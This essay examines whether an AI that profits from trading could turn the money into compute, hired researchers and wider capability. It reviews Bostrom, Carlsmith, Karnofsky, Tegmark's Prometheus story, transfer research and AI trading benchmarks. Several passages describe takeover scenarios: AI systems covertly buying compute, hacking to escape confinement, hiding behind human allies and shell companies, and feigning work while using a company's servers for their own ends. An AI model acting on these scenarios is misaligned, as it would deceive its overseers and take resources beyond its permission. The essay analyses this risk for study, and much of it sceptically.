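# Whether economic capability transfers across domains: how AI could turn financial gains into compute, hackers and research

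## The argument from trading profits to wider capability

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system that is strong in one field could become strong in many others. The same general ability may serve many tasks, so that a system good at one of them is also good at the rest. Or the system may earn money and spend it on hardware, skilled people and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Other writers on AI risk have since given their own versions, which differ considerably in how much they depend on the money.

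Suppose an AI system can only forecast share and currency prices and place trades. It cannot write a letter, break into a computer or design a chip. If its forecasts beat everyone else's and its trading account keeps growing, how could it come to matter outside finance?

### Two routes

A domain is a field of activity, such as trading, hacking or AI research, with its own tasks and measures of success. Economic capability is the ability to make money by trading, selling work or running a business. The trading system has plenty of economic capability but no other kind, so the question is how it could become capable in other domains.

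One route to wider capability is ability transfer, in which skill in one domain brings skill in another because both draw on the same underlying ability. Perhaps nobody can forecast prices really well without a good model of companies, governments and crowds, and a system with such a model would also plan and persuade well. The other route is conversion by purchase, in which someone uses money gained in one domain to buy capability in another. For example, the system's owner could hire hackers even if the system itself stays as narrow as it was at the start.

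Ability can transfer without producing profits, and profits can buy resources without any ability transferring. A trading system might understand the world well enough to do other tasks, yet earn almost nothing because a hundred competitors understand it just as well. A bundle of statistical tricks that is useless outside its own market could still earn its owner $5 billion a year, enough to fund a very large research laboratory. The two routes therefore need separate evidence. Testing a trading model on hacking problems would help show whether its ability transfers, while chip prices help show what its profits could buy. Anyone who switches from one route to the other whenever an objection comes up will make the argument look stronger than it is.

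Money has an advantage over skill because it is more fungible, meaning that it is easier to exchange for or use as another resource. A dollar earned trading currencies buys as much computing time as a dollar earned trading wheat. But some of the resources that matter here may be scarce, slow to make or not for sale, which would limit what money could buy.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human level, could take control of the world if it wanted to. He declines to measure such a system with a single number. Suppose, he writes, that we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a collection of special-purpose programs that solve IQ questions and little besides. (The same goes for a spectacular trading record.) So he lists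 six tasks that matter strategically, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it excels at one of them sufficiently:

- Intelligence amplification is skill at AI programming and related research, with which a system can raise its own intelligence.
- Strategizing is planning and forecasting in the service of distant goals, including against intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation is the modelling and persuasion of people. A system could use it to recruit supporters, sway governments or talk its keepers into letting it out.
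- Hacking, the finding and exploiting of security flaws, yields stolen computing power and money, escape from confinement, and control of infrastructure.
- Technology research covers the design of advanced technologies, for military force, surveillance or the settlement of space.
- Economic productivity is skill at intellectual work that earns money. The resulting wealth can buy influence, services and resources, hardware among them.

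The trading system belongs under the last heading, but the threshold for a superpower is very high. Bostrom defines the superpowers in relative terms. *Superintelligence 8*, the opening post of a 2014 online reading group's session on the chapter, explains that a capability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Two agents therefore cannot have the same superpower at once. The most profitable trading firm on earth falls far short of this threshold, so Bostrom's conclusions about what a superpower would make possible do not carry over to a system that is only the world's best trader.

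He also holds that some superpowers can produce others. A system strong enough at intelligence amplification could make itself smarter and then build whatever skills it lacked, including social ones. He calls these skills part of its "indirect reach". A strategizing system might gain them less directly, for instance by getting into a position where human researchers work on improving it. His other example of a sufficient starting set is strategizing combined with social manipulation. Economic productivity alone is not among his examples, and he finds it conceivable that a very large collective of human-like minds would have it but lack the ability to strategize.

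Bostrom says he is unsure whether a system could have one superpower for long without the others. Creating a machine with any one of them seems to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as creating human-level AI in general, which supports the idea that ability transfers. He then describes a specialised engineering AI that is adept at molecular design and helpless in other domains, but he doubts this example because real engineering may require understanding what users want, what goes wrong in practice and how to procure materials. The same doubt applies to trading, but with less force, because placing a buy order is much simpler than building a machine, and the trader can see the profit or loss within days.

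In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an early AI that becomes better than they are at designing AI, improves itself in a rapid cascade, and acquires the whole set of superpowers. It engages in "licit or illicit economic activity" to pay for computing power and data only afterwards, during a period of covert preparation. An argument that begins with trading profits needs the reverse order, in which the AI makes money first and then uses it to buy intelligence, and Bostrom's chapter offers little support for that.

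### A trading AI in the reading group

Members of the reading group also discussed the backward version. One saw tremendous risk in an AI that could beat the world in a narrow field such as finance or war. It would operate inside an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund (a private investment fund) or a national military, and by the time anyone wanted to stop it, it might be too late. Another member asked why a financial AI was so threatening. The answer was that hedge funds gain billions, but an AI that gained trillions would give whoever controlled it enough power to move in dangerous new directions, including research into more general AI. Someone replied that the world would shut its stock markets before it tolerated such a trader, which is an objection to the last premise below.

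Another comment in *Superintelligence 8* comes closest to the case at the start of this section. The commenter imagined a financial AI that only ever learned to place buy and sell orders, and thought it could still do catastrophic damage by acquiring a very large share of the world's assets. If it set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway cascade of AI improvement), it would do so "via investing money in hiring more labor", since it would do none of the labour itself. The commenter added that this AI would have to be much better than its competition.

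Here the profits buy new capability, and no ability transfers from trading to other domains. But a system that only places trading orders cannot hire anybody, because it cannot write the advertisement or judge the candidates. Nor can it notice that a new laboratory is wasting its budget. The AI supplies only the money, so a person or organisation has to spend it, and the result depends on their judgement.

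Elsewhere in the thread, members fill this gap by quietly giving the AI extra skills. One granted that trading might bring in some billions of dollars, but held that to get further the AI would have to buy companies and run them. *Superintelligence 8* records the suggestion that intelligence amplification matters far more than the other superpowers, and another member replied that lots of funds would probably do as well if the system also had roughly human social skill. Both members may be right, but running companies and dealing with people are new domains, so a system that can do these things has already transferred some of its capability. The post itself relays a more general doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

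### Money in the hands of a power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered money as a resource for an AI that wants power for itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would bring them. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. The order-placing trader is not one of these systems, because it has no plans beyond its next trade.

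Carlsmith lists financial resources among the mechanisms that a power-seeking system might use. It could get them by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or gaining influence over the wealthy. He does not estimate the amounts, which depend on where the system starts, what it can do, and what constraints and competition it meets. He considers compute, meaning computing hardware and the operations it performs, very useful to such a system, which could run more copies of itself, run them faster, and train new AI systems. The system might hack, buy, rent or manufacture more compute, but he notes that it may have to compete for it in an economy full of AI, and that factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars. It could also pay people for their labour, including people willing to break the law, or obtain that labour through promises, persuasion or threats.

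Carlsmith drew up this inventory partly to show how hard it is to get from seeking power to having it. An AI far better than the best individual worker may still lose to the best human organisations with the best tools, including AI tools. New capabilities can require data, as well as trial and error that money can't speed up beyond the pace of real-world events. He also points out that if a system's original training took enormous resources, the training needed to improve it might take even more, although methods can become more efficient. On this account, money can buy some capabilities, but it is far from clear that it can buy the important ones.

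Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives money a larger role in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets superpowers aside and supposes that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could work in well-paid jobs such as quantitative trading and use their earnings to buy or rent hardware for more copies, until there are billions.

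In this version, each purchase is clearly useful because it buys another copy of an AI already known to be capable. Karnofsky assumes that his AI can do every remote job from the start, including trading, so its ability extends across domains before it earns anything. He admits that it is hard to say how fast a population of such AIs could make money in markets, though he thinks it quite possible that they would amass huge resources quickly. His argument does not cover a system that can trade but cannot do the other jobs.

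### The Omega team

The most detailed account of AI earnings turning into AI capability is fictional. *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt in Nautilus from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), follows the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, and Prometheus, an AI they have built mainly to excel at programming AI systems. When they launch it one morning, it is slightly worse than they are at this work but much faster. Five hours later, its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks, and that night they put it to work earning money.

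The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus writes a separate narrow program for each kind of task it can handle, and the Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division. Each dollar of rent earns more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the earnings on more computing time. If the money doubled every eight hours, $1,000 would become $1 million in a little over three days. But the Omegas begin to run out of tasks, and they find that they cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting notice.

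They next consider the stock market but reject it. New rules on derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) have limited their options, and although they expect Prometheus to get much better returns than other investors, they expect to earn far more by selling their own products. They then consider computer games, which might turn $1 million of computing into $250 million within about a week, or eight doublings. A security specialist persuades them not to, because game code running on players' machines might give Prometheus a way to escape. They choose animated films and series instead. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

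The Omegas then pay engineers to build data centres, using shell companies to hide their involvement. Later the team hires many first-rate scientists and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending the reports come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years the hired staff are producing better computer hardware than any before, and the Omegas reserve it for Prometheus.

Tegmark's plot is informative, though it isn't evidence that such things can happen, and he leaves it to readers to decide whether anything like it could. Prometheus can program AI before it earns any money, so the money speeds up a process that its skill has already started. The scientists succeed quickly because Prometheus has worked out the answers for them. If Prometheus could only trade, the Omegas would still have their billions, their data centres and their scientists, but no reports to give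 out. They would be in the same position as any rich company that wants better AI. And when Tegmark looked for the fastest way for a very capable AI to get rich, he had his characters pass over trading.

### Eight premises

Taken apart, the argument from trading profits to wider capability has eight premises.

1. Ability transfers across domains, or else a narrow system earns enough without it. If the first half holds, a good trader is already on its way to being a good hacker or researcher. If only the second holds, purchase has to do everything.
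2. AI can beat markets. This means beating other traders, many of whom also use AI, after paying all the costs of trading.
3. The profits can grow large. A method that earns well on $10 million may earn nothing on $10 billion, because large orders move prices against the trader who places them. The Omegas met the equivalent when they ran short of tasks.
4. Money buys compute, in useful quantities and soon enough to matter.
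5. Money buys skilled people, or their equivalent in the form of other AI systems for hire.
6. Compute and skilled work, once bought, produce better AI.
7. The gains compound faster than rivals' gains. The economist Robin Hanson invented a test case for this in 2008, in *Fund UberTool?*, where a company keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself.
8. The holder can keep the money, and go on using it, when others object.

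Multiplying the premises' probabilities together would be a mistake, because the premises are not independent and the conclusion could hold without some of them. Eight premises at 80 percent each would give about 17 percent only if they were independent and all necessary. If ability transfers fully, a system that trades well can also do AI research and could become dangerous without trading at all; premises 2 to 5 would then affect how fast that happens. A very large supply of compute might partly make up for a shortage of researchers. Money can also come from somewhere other than trading, as it did for the Omegas.

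The narrow trader, though, can't take most of these detours. Without transfer, it has to beat the market, do so on a large scale, and find whatever it lacks for sale, and the argument for it is only as strong as the weakest of those steps. Premise 7 is also harder to satisfy than it first appears, because it concerns relative position. Bostrom makes the general point that an agent's power to shape the future depends on how its capabilities compare with those of agents who want something else. If a fund and its rivals all double their research budgets, the fund gets better AI but doesn't extend its lead.

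### Who holds the money

How difficult each premise is to satisfy depends on the holder. Premises 4 and 5 are formally the easiest for a company or fund, because it can open accounts, lease data centres and employ people under ordinary contracts. The remaining obstacles are price and supply. But a company with a convincing plan can also raise money from investors, so premises 2 and 3 depend on whether trading adds much to what it could have had anyway. Premise 8 is the weakest for a company or fund, because others can change the laws it operates under.

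A state barely needs the trading premises, since it can tax and borrow. It can also direct firms and people within its borders as no fund can, which makes much of premise 8 easier to satisfy at home. Abroad, it faces other states. Bostrom gives the example that even while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, trying to conquer the world with them would have brought almost unthinkable losses. He adds that a much greater technological lead could reduce such losses, so for a state the argument depends mainly on premises 6 and 7.

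Nearly every step is harder for an AI acting for itself. It needs accounts, a legal identity or someone to lend it one, and servers that nobody will switch off. Carlsmith gives an example of how easily this can fail, in which a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. More capable systems might do better. Cold Takes describes AIs that recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, so that everything officially belongs to people. But this takes skill at persuasion and concealment, which an AI doesn't gain from being good at forecasting prices. An AI trying to keep its own profits must therefore already be good at several things besides trading, which makes ability transfer close to indispensable in this case.

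The legal owner of the money and computers may not be the one in control. Karnofsky imagines AIs that appear to be working hard to make profits for a company while they use its servers for their own purposes. The Omegas, who own the money and the shell companies throughout, worry about the same thing. They keep Prometheus off the internet and wipe the memory of its transcription program after every audio file, because they do not know what its goals will become as it improves itself.

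## Whether skill at one task brings skill at others

People who expect a good trading system to also become good at hacking or research usually cite general intelligence as the reason. The term has two common meanings, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by the system's own goals and would rarely happen by chance. He suggests measuring efficiency by dividing how much a system optimises by the resources it uses. Because the definition requires optimisation across domains, a system that can only place trades doesn't meet it, however much money it makes. People aren't born able to work out special relativity or build skyscrapers, but they learned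 to do both, and a generally intelligent machine could likewise learn fields its designers never thought about.

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. Researchers look for such a variable with factor analysis or the related principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people, one component typically captures 40 to 60 percent of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer distinguishes this pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which many psychologists reject even though they accept the pattern. If every test draws on a large sample of small abilities,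 and the samples overlap, the scores will correlate without any central capacity.

Yudkowsky's definition is about what one system could learn to do, while the psychologists' common factor is about how the members of a group differ. That factor can be very strong even if learning one task never helps any member with another.

### How scores can correlate without transfer

Three hypothetical companies each train a model on trading and hacking. Every $1 million spent on training in one skill adds 20 points to the model's score on that skill and nothing to the other. The first company spends $1 million on each skill, the second $2 million and the third $3 million, so their models score 20, 40 and 60 on both skills. The correlation between the two scores is 1, the highest possible, and a single factor explains every difference between the models, even though training in one skill doesn't improve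 the other.

Now the first company spends another $2 million on trading. Its trading score rises to 60 and its hacking score stays at 20. Anyone relying on the earlier results would have predicted a hacking score of 60. The correlation across the three models drops to 0.

Here the common cause was the size of the budget. In people, it might be health, schooling or some property of the brain. To find out whether training transfers, researchers have to train one group, leave a comparable group untrained, and test both on a different task.

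### Training in chess, music and memory

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments like this. They call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related field, as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer when the fields have little in common, as with algebra and Chinese. According to a theory from 1901, transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, which would make near transfer common and far transfer rare.

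Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reviewed the evidence on chess, music and working memory (the ability to briefly hold and manipulate information). Chess players outscore non-players on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, and stronger players tend to outscore weaker ones, but this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. In the experiments, which mostly tested children, chess training raised scores on other cognitive and school tests by 0.34 standard deviations, music training by 0.16 and working-memory training by 0.12. A gain of 0.34 would be worthwhile, moving an average child to about the 63rd percentile.

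The gains shrink as the experiments get better. Some studies compare the trained children with a group that carries on as usual, while others give the comparison group a different engaging activity, so that both groups enjoy the novelty and expect to improve. Music training had an effect of 0.25 when the comparison group carried on as usual, but only 0.03 when it had another activity. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study gave the comparison group another activity, and it found an effect of 0.10. Near transfer was much more robust. Working-memory training had an effect of about 0.45 on other memory tasks with either kind of comparison group.

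Two years later, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues pooled the existing meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people, and added video games and exercise games to the list. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the far-transfer effect was zero. They attribute the promising results of early studies to small samples. A typical experiment had about 20 people in each group, but reliably detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175. With such small groups, only a large and probably lucky result is statistically significant. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala put the corrected effects of different kinds of training between −0.03 and 0.02 and conclude that far transfer does not exist.

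That is probably too strong. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) object in *Near and far transfer* that a later study of music by Sala and Gobet excluded near-transfer results for some groups of studies and not for others. They reanalysed the data and found a significant effect of 0.234, which is small even if they are right.

Schooling offers better evidence for broad gains. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* cites a meta-analysis of 42 data sets with over 600,000 people, in which each extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. The gain was largest for starting school a year earlier, at 5.23 points, and smallest for a year of higher education, at 1.20, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, which casts doubt on the higher-education gain. But an IQ score combines the results of many subtests, so it can rise without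 a gain in general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used data on people followed from childhood to old age and linked schooling to better results on particular subtests, but not to the general factor. School may raise IQ scores by teaching many separate skills rather than by improving general ability.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, because a child in a chess experiment has already learned a great deal and practises only briefly, whereas training builds nearly all of a model's abilities from nothing. The experiments therefore do not rule out far transfer in AI, but they do undermine the argument that, because clever people tend to be good at many things, getting good at one thing must make a mind better at the rest.

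### What benchmark scores have in common

AI models show an even stronger common factor than people do. A model that does well on one benchmark, a standard set of tasks in a field such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge, usually does well on most others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from a group that tracks AI progress, finds that one component captures about half the variation in scores. Other analyses give higher figures. The share is almost 70 percent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 75 percent, across 156 models and ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5 percent for 83 models on six kinds of creative task. Krakauer gets 90 percent from 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites a 2024 analysis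 of 591 models that got 66 percent.

These shares depend heavily on which models and tests are included. Models from 2025 outperform models from 2019 at almost everything, so mixing them produces high correlations whatever the cause. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. Krakauer therefore split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from 2023 to early 2024, 80 percent in the next period, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The last group contains only four models, so the drop may mean very little.

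*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, covering over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. It compared six possible structures, ranging from six unrelated abilities to a single general one. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. The paper also found that making models larger helps overall, but that progress on one benchmark can go with worse results on another. These data therefore show a general factor, but individual skills can still change independently, and even in opposite directions.

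The Epoch AI post describes two possible explanations for the general factor, under which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for each one. The three imaginary companies above are examples of the contingent world.

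Epoch AI finds a hint of the contingent world in the second, much weaker component of its data. Models high on this component are good at operating software as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic programming. If one ability governed everything, that effort should have made them outstanding at mathematics too. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because the second component is only borderline significant. It suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual task that developers have not trained for and check whether general capability predicts success at it.

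### Two tests in stock and prediction markets

Live trading comes fairly close to such a task, because tomorrow's prices cannot be in a model's training data. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 language models the same trading software for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model received prices, news and a record of its holdings, and decided what share of its portfolio to put into each asset. One portfolio held 15 large American stocks, and the other held contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire.

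Yu and colleagues measured general ability by scores from LMArena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. The rank correlation between these scores and returns was 0.054 for stocks, which is close to zero, and −0.38 for Polymarket, where models with higher scores tended to do worse. Success in one market didn't carry over to the other either. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return, 6.25 percent, but lost about 34 percent on Polymarket. Models built for long reasoning had no advantage.

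This is weaker evidence against ability transfer than it appears, because 50 days is a very short trial. A stock portfolio that fluctuates by about 10 percent a year, as these did, can easily gain or lose 4 or 5 percent in that time by luck, and only 4.5 percentage points separated the best model from the worst. Much of that luck was shared, though, since the models were choosing from the same 15 stocks. With 21 models, a correlation as far from zero as −0.38 would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. The models were also all fairly capable, and it is hard to detect an effect of ability on returns when ability varies so little. Popularity with LMArena's voters is also an imperfect measure of ability.

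Yu and colleagues checked whether the models were just guessing by recalculating the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. The delay cost about 2 percent on Polymarket, which suggests the models made some use of fresh news. In stocks, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a longer test on past data. It covered 82 trading days from March to June 2025, chosen so that the models could not have seen the outcomes in training. Each model started with $100,000 and could trade 20 large American stocks once a day. The most useful comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of them trained to reason at length. The reasoning version returned 2.5 percent and the ordinary version 2.4 percent, but the reasoning version's largest fall from a peak was 14.9 percent, against 11.2 percent for the other. Reasoning models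 made fewer arithmetic mistakes but produced more output in the wrong format.

The rankings were also unstable. GPT-OSS-120B came last when the market was falling and first when it was rising, which looks more like risk-taking than skill. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat a simple strategy of buying all 20 stocks and holding them, yet in the main results eight of the 13 models earned higher returns than that. Chen and colleagues left out trading costs, so those returns are overstated.

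A more basic limit of both tests is that competition can wipe out the profit from understanding the economy well. Poor returns therefore can't show that general ability fails to transfer to economic understanding, though they do count against the idea that a generally capable model will automatically be profitable.

### Forecasting outside the market

Forecasting questions avoid part of this problem, because a forecaster gets credit for being right even when everybody else is right too. General models do much better on these questions. In 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The leading systems came from start-ups that specialise in forecasting and build software around a model. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months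 behind.

The small gap between the general model and the specialists suggests that most forecasting skill comes from things the general model already does, such as reading news, recalling how often similar events have happened and weighing evidence. If good forecasting needed a separate ability, the general model should trail by much more. This is the best evidence so far that ability transfers to economic prediction. However, developers may also have trained their general models on forecasting questions, in which case some of the skill came from that training rather than from transfer.

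The skill also carries over unevenly to other kinds of forecast. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there told Astral Codex Ten that the systems were probably still worse at these than the best humans. The systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year, and they were wrong. Anyone using a forecasting system to plan AI research or investment needs answers to both kinds of question.

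### Economies and eclipses

A system can predict astronomical events well without being able to predict economies. For example, a short program that contains the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon can time eclipses far into the future, but it is useless for forecasting inflation. It is less clear whether a system could predict economies well and be hopeless at predicting astronomical events.

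A model trained only on prices could become ten times better at predicting them without getting better at anything else. It takes in past prices and trading volumes and puts out expected prices. Nothing in its training would make it represent the Moon's orbit, for example, and it has no way to take in a question about the orbit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI, and the price model is narrow in the same way.

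A system that forecasts economies by understanding what drives them is a harder case. Food prices depend on the weather, exports on wars, and electricity supply occasionally on solar storms, so the system would have to learn a little about many fields, most likely by reading. It might know no astronomy at the start, but it would be very odd if it could follow a central bank's reasoning and could not learn to use an eclipse table. Yudkowsky's definition depends more on how easily the system could learn astronomy than on whether it already knows any.

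Even a system with plenty of general ability and a superhuman record in one field might learn another without becoming superhuman in it, because extra intelligence doesn't always improve results. Eclipse forecasts are already so accurate that it can hardly improve them. Nobody can name the day on which a particular distant star will explode, and a brilliant economist would do no better, because the necessary observations are missing. Limited data also constrains some economic forecasts, since small errors in what a forecaster knows today can grow into large ones later, as they do in weather forecasts.

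A language model with trading tools differs from the price model because its developers train it on an enormous range of text and on tasks such as programming before anyone connects it to market data and a brokerage account. It can explain an eclipse, and probably write a program to predict one, before it places its first order. If it also turns out to be a good hacker, that skill came from the same broad training as its skill at trading. General training improved its trading, but the ability-transfer form of the argument from trading profits requires trading to improve everything else.

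The intermediate case is a general model that a fund trains further on trading. The extra training might improve its hacking or research in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. Epoch AI notes that developers spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which they would hardly need if training in one industry also brought skill in the others. It adds that such environments might still generalise well. The human experiments suggest small gains at best, though results from children learning chess may not apply to language models.

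### Whether AI's skills keep widening

Some people think these distinctions will soon stop mattering. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a newsletter essay, criticises the assumption that AI will get better at what it already does but acquire no new skills. In 2021 AI could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short snippets of code. By August 2026 it was writing software on its own and settling old mathematical conjectures every week. Most of its impressive abilities are in fields where it was nearly useless five years earlier, so the simplest extrapolation is that it will soon be good at things it is now bad at. The essay doesn't predict which skills will come next or in what order.

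This is hard to fault as a forecast about the field, because anyone who spent the past five years betting that AI would not learn some particular skill has lost many of those bets. Sceptics usually reply that progress remains uneven, and there is good evidence for that too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one test of spatial memory when it worked from images, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of their contents. Sceptics also argue that many jobs can be learned only by doing them, because the relevant data do not exist until someone deals with real customers and competitors.

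Both sides can be right, because AI can gain skills in more fields without skill in one bringing skill in another. If Epoch AI's contingent world is real, AI becomes competent in field after field because developers keep paying for data and training in each, and this will continue for as long as they can afford it. That would help the purchase route, since money would buy new abilities, but it would do little for a system whose only strength is trading. The skills in the newsletter's history also belong to a succession of models, each trained by a company at great expense. A trading system built in 2024 did not learn to prove theorems when its successors did. Its owner can replace it with a newer, broader model, but so can every competitor with access to the same one.

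## How AI systems perform in real markets

Some quantitative funds have beaten markets for decades by using statistical models to find and trade on small regularities in prices. The best known, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, has been highly profitable since around 1990. These models are close to the narrow trader in the argument, since they only trade. If they count as AI, the premise that AI can beat markets is true of at least a few systems. But the funds keep their methods secret, and their success is weak evidence about language models, which work quite differently.

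Some people give a general language model an account and tell it to trade. Most of these models have lost money. Others build a specialised forecasting system around a model and use its probabilities to place bets. A few of these systems have made money, mostly starting from small sums.

### Language models with trading accounts

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Business Standard describes four contests between eight of the most capable models at the time, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Each model received $10,000 per contest and traded American technology stocks for two weeks. The instructions varied by contest and included playing defensively, reacting to rivals and trading with a lot of borrowed money. Together the models lost about a third of the $320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 achieved the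 best result, in the contest where it had information about its rivals' performance. It placed 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions.

Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading arenas. In every arena at least one model made money, but the median model was profitable in only two.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks the models are good at research but don't know how much weight to give the things that move a share price, such as an analyst's rating or a sale by a company insider. He says they also trade at the wrong times, in the wrong amounts and too often, which adds to trading costs. Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so Azhang has a commercial reason to say that a model alone isn't enough.

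Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) quantify these explanations in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for a company that ran two fleets of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to complete tasks in multiple steps. Their data cover February to August 2026. In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model, spent 21 days trading memecoins with real money. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends on little besides their popularity. The median account kept about half its money, and 16 percent of accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so an account that reinvests everything loses half its value to fees in about 30 trades.

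The second fleet lost money even before fees. Its agents traded futures on the Hyperliquid exchange, mostly with simulated money at live prices, and about 100 of them were active at a time. Between 8 June and 26 July they lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41 percent of their completed trades were profitable, compared with 50 percent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The simulation left out some costs of real trading, so the same decisions would probably have lost more with real money.

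Barton and colleagues traced the losses to several habits:

- **Size.** The typical agent took positions worth five times the money behind them, whether the market was calm or wild. The exchange rules forced 205 of 6,400 positions to close because their losses had used up that money, and these few positions accounted for 74 percent of the gross losses.
- **Timing.** Agents chased assets that had just moved. The typical purchase came after a move of about 1.4 percent over four hours, and the next four hours brought no gain.
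- **Attention.** The software showed agents the three biggest risers. They picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was almost identical but missing from the list.
- **Exits.** In 43 percent of positions the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favour within a day, but almost half of those positions closed at a loss.

Better discipline would have reduced the losses, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made the fleet profitable. A rule that automatically closed each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. Bad habits explain why the losses were so large, but the agents also lacked an edge, which is a trader's expected profit per dollar traded, before the trader's own effect on prices. Neither fleet could predict the direction of prices well enough to profit.

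A stronger model might not have fixed this. When the company replayed 416 recorded situations with three frontier models, it found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. But the situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

Moran argues that the arenas handicap the models, which lack a large fund's private research and fast, cheap trading. He expects the same agent to do better inside a high-end hedge fund. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it publicly, and part of the improvement would come from the fund's resources.

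### A more favourable trial

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) are much more positive. In *When Agents Trade*, they conclude that language-model agents can trade effectively and consistently beat a buy-and-hold strategy. They combined four agent designs with five models and let each combination make one decision a day, from August to September 2025, on Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. The prices were live, but the portfolios were simulated, and the returns formula has no term for trading costs.

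The paper's results don't support the word "consistently". The best agent on Tesla made 40.8 percent, less than the 46.9 percent from simply holding the stock. Of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset, 23 earned more than holding the asset. Sixteen of those 23 were in BioMarin, the only one of the four assets whose price fell, and an agent can easily do better than holding a falling asset by owning less of it.

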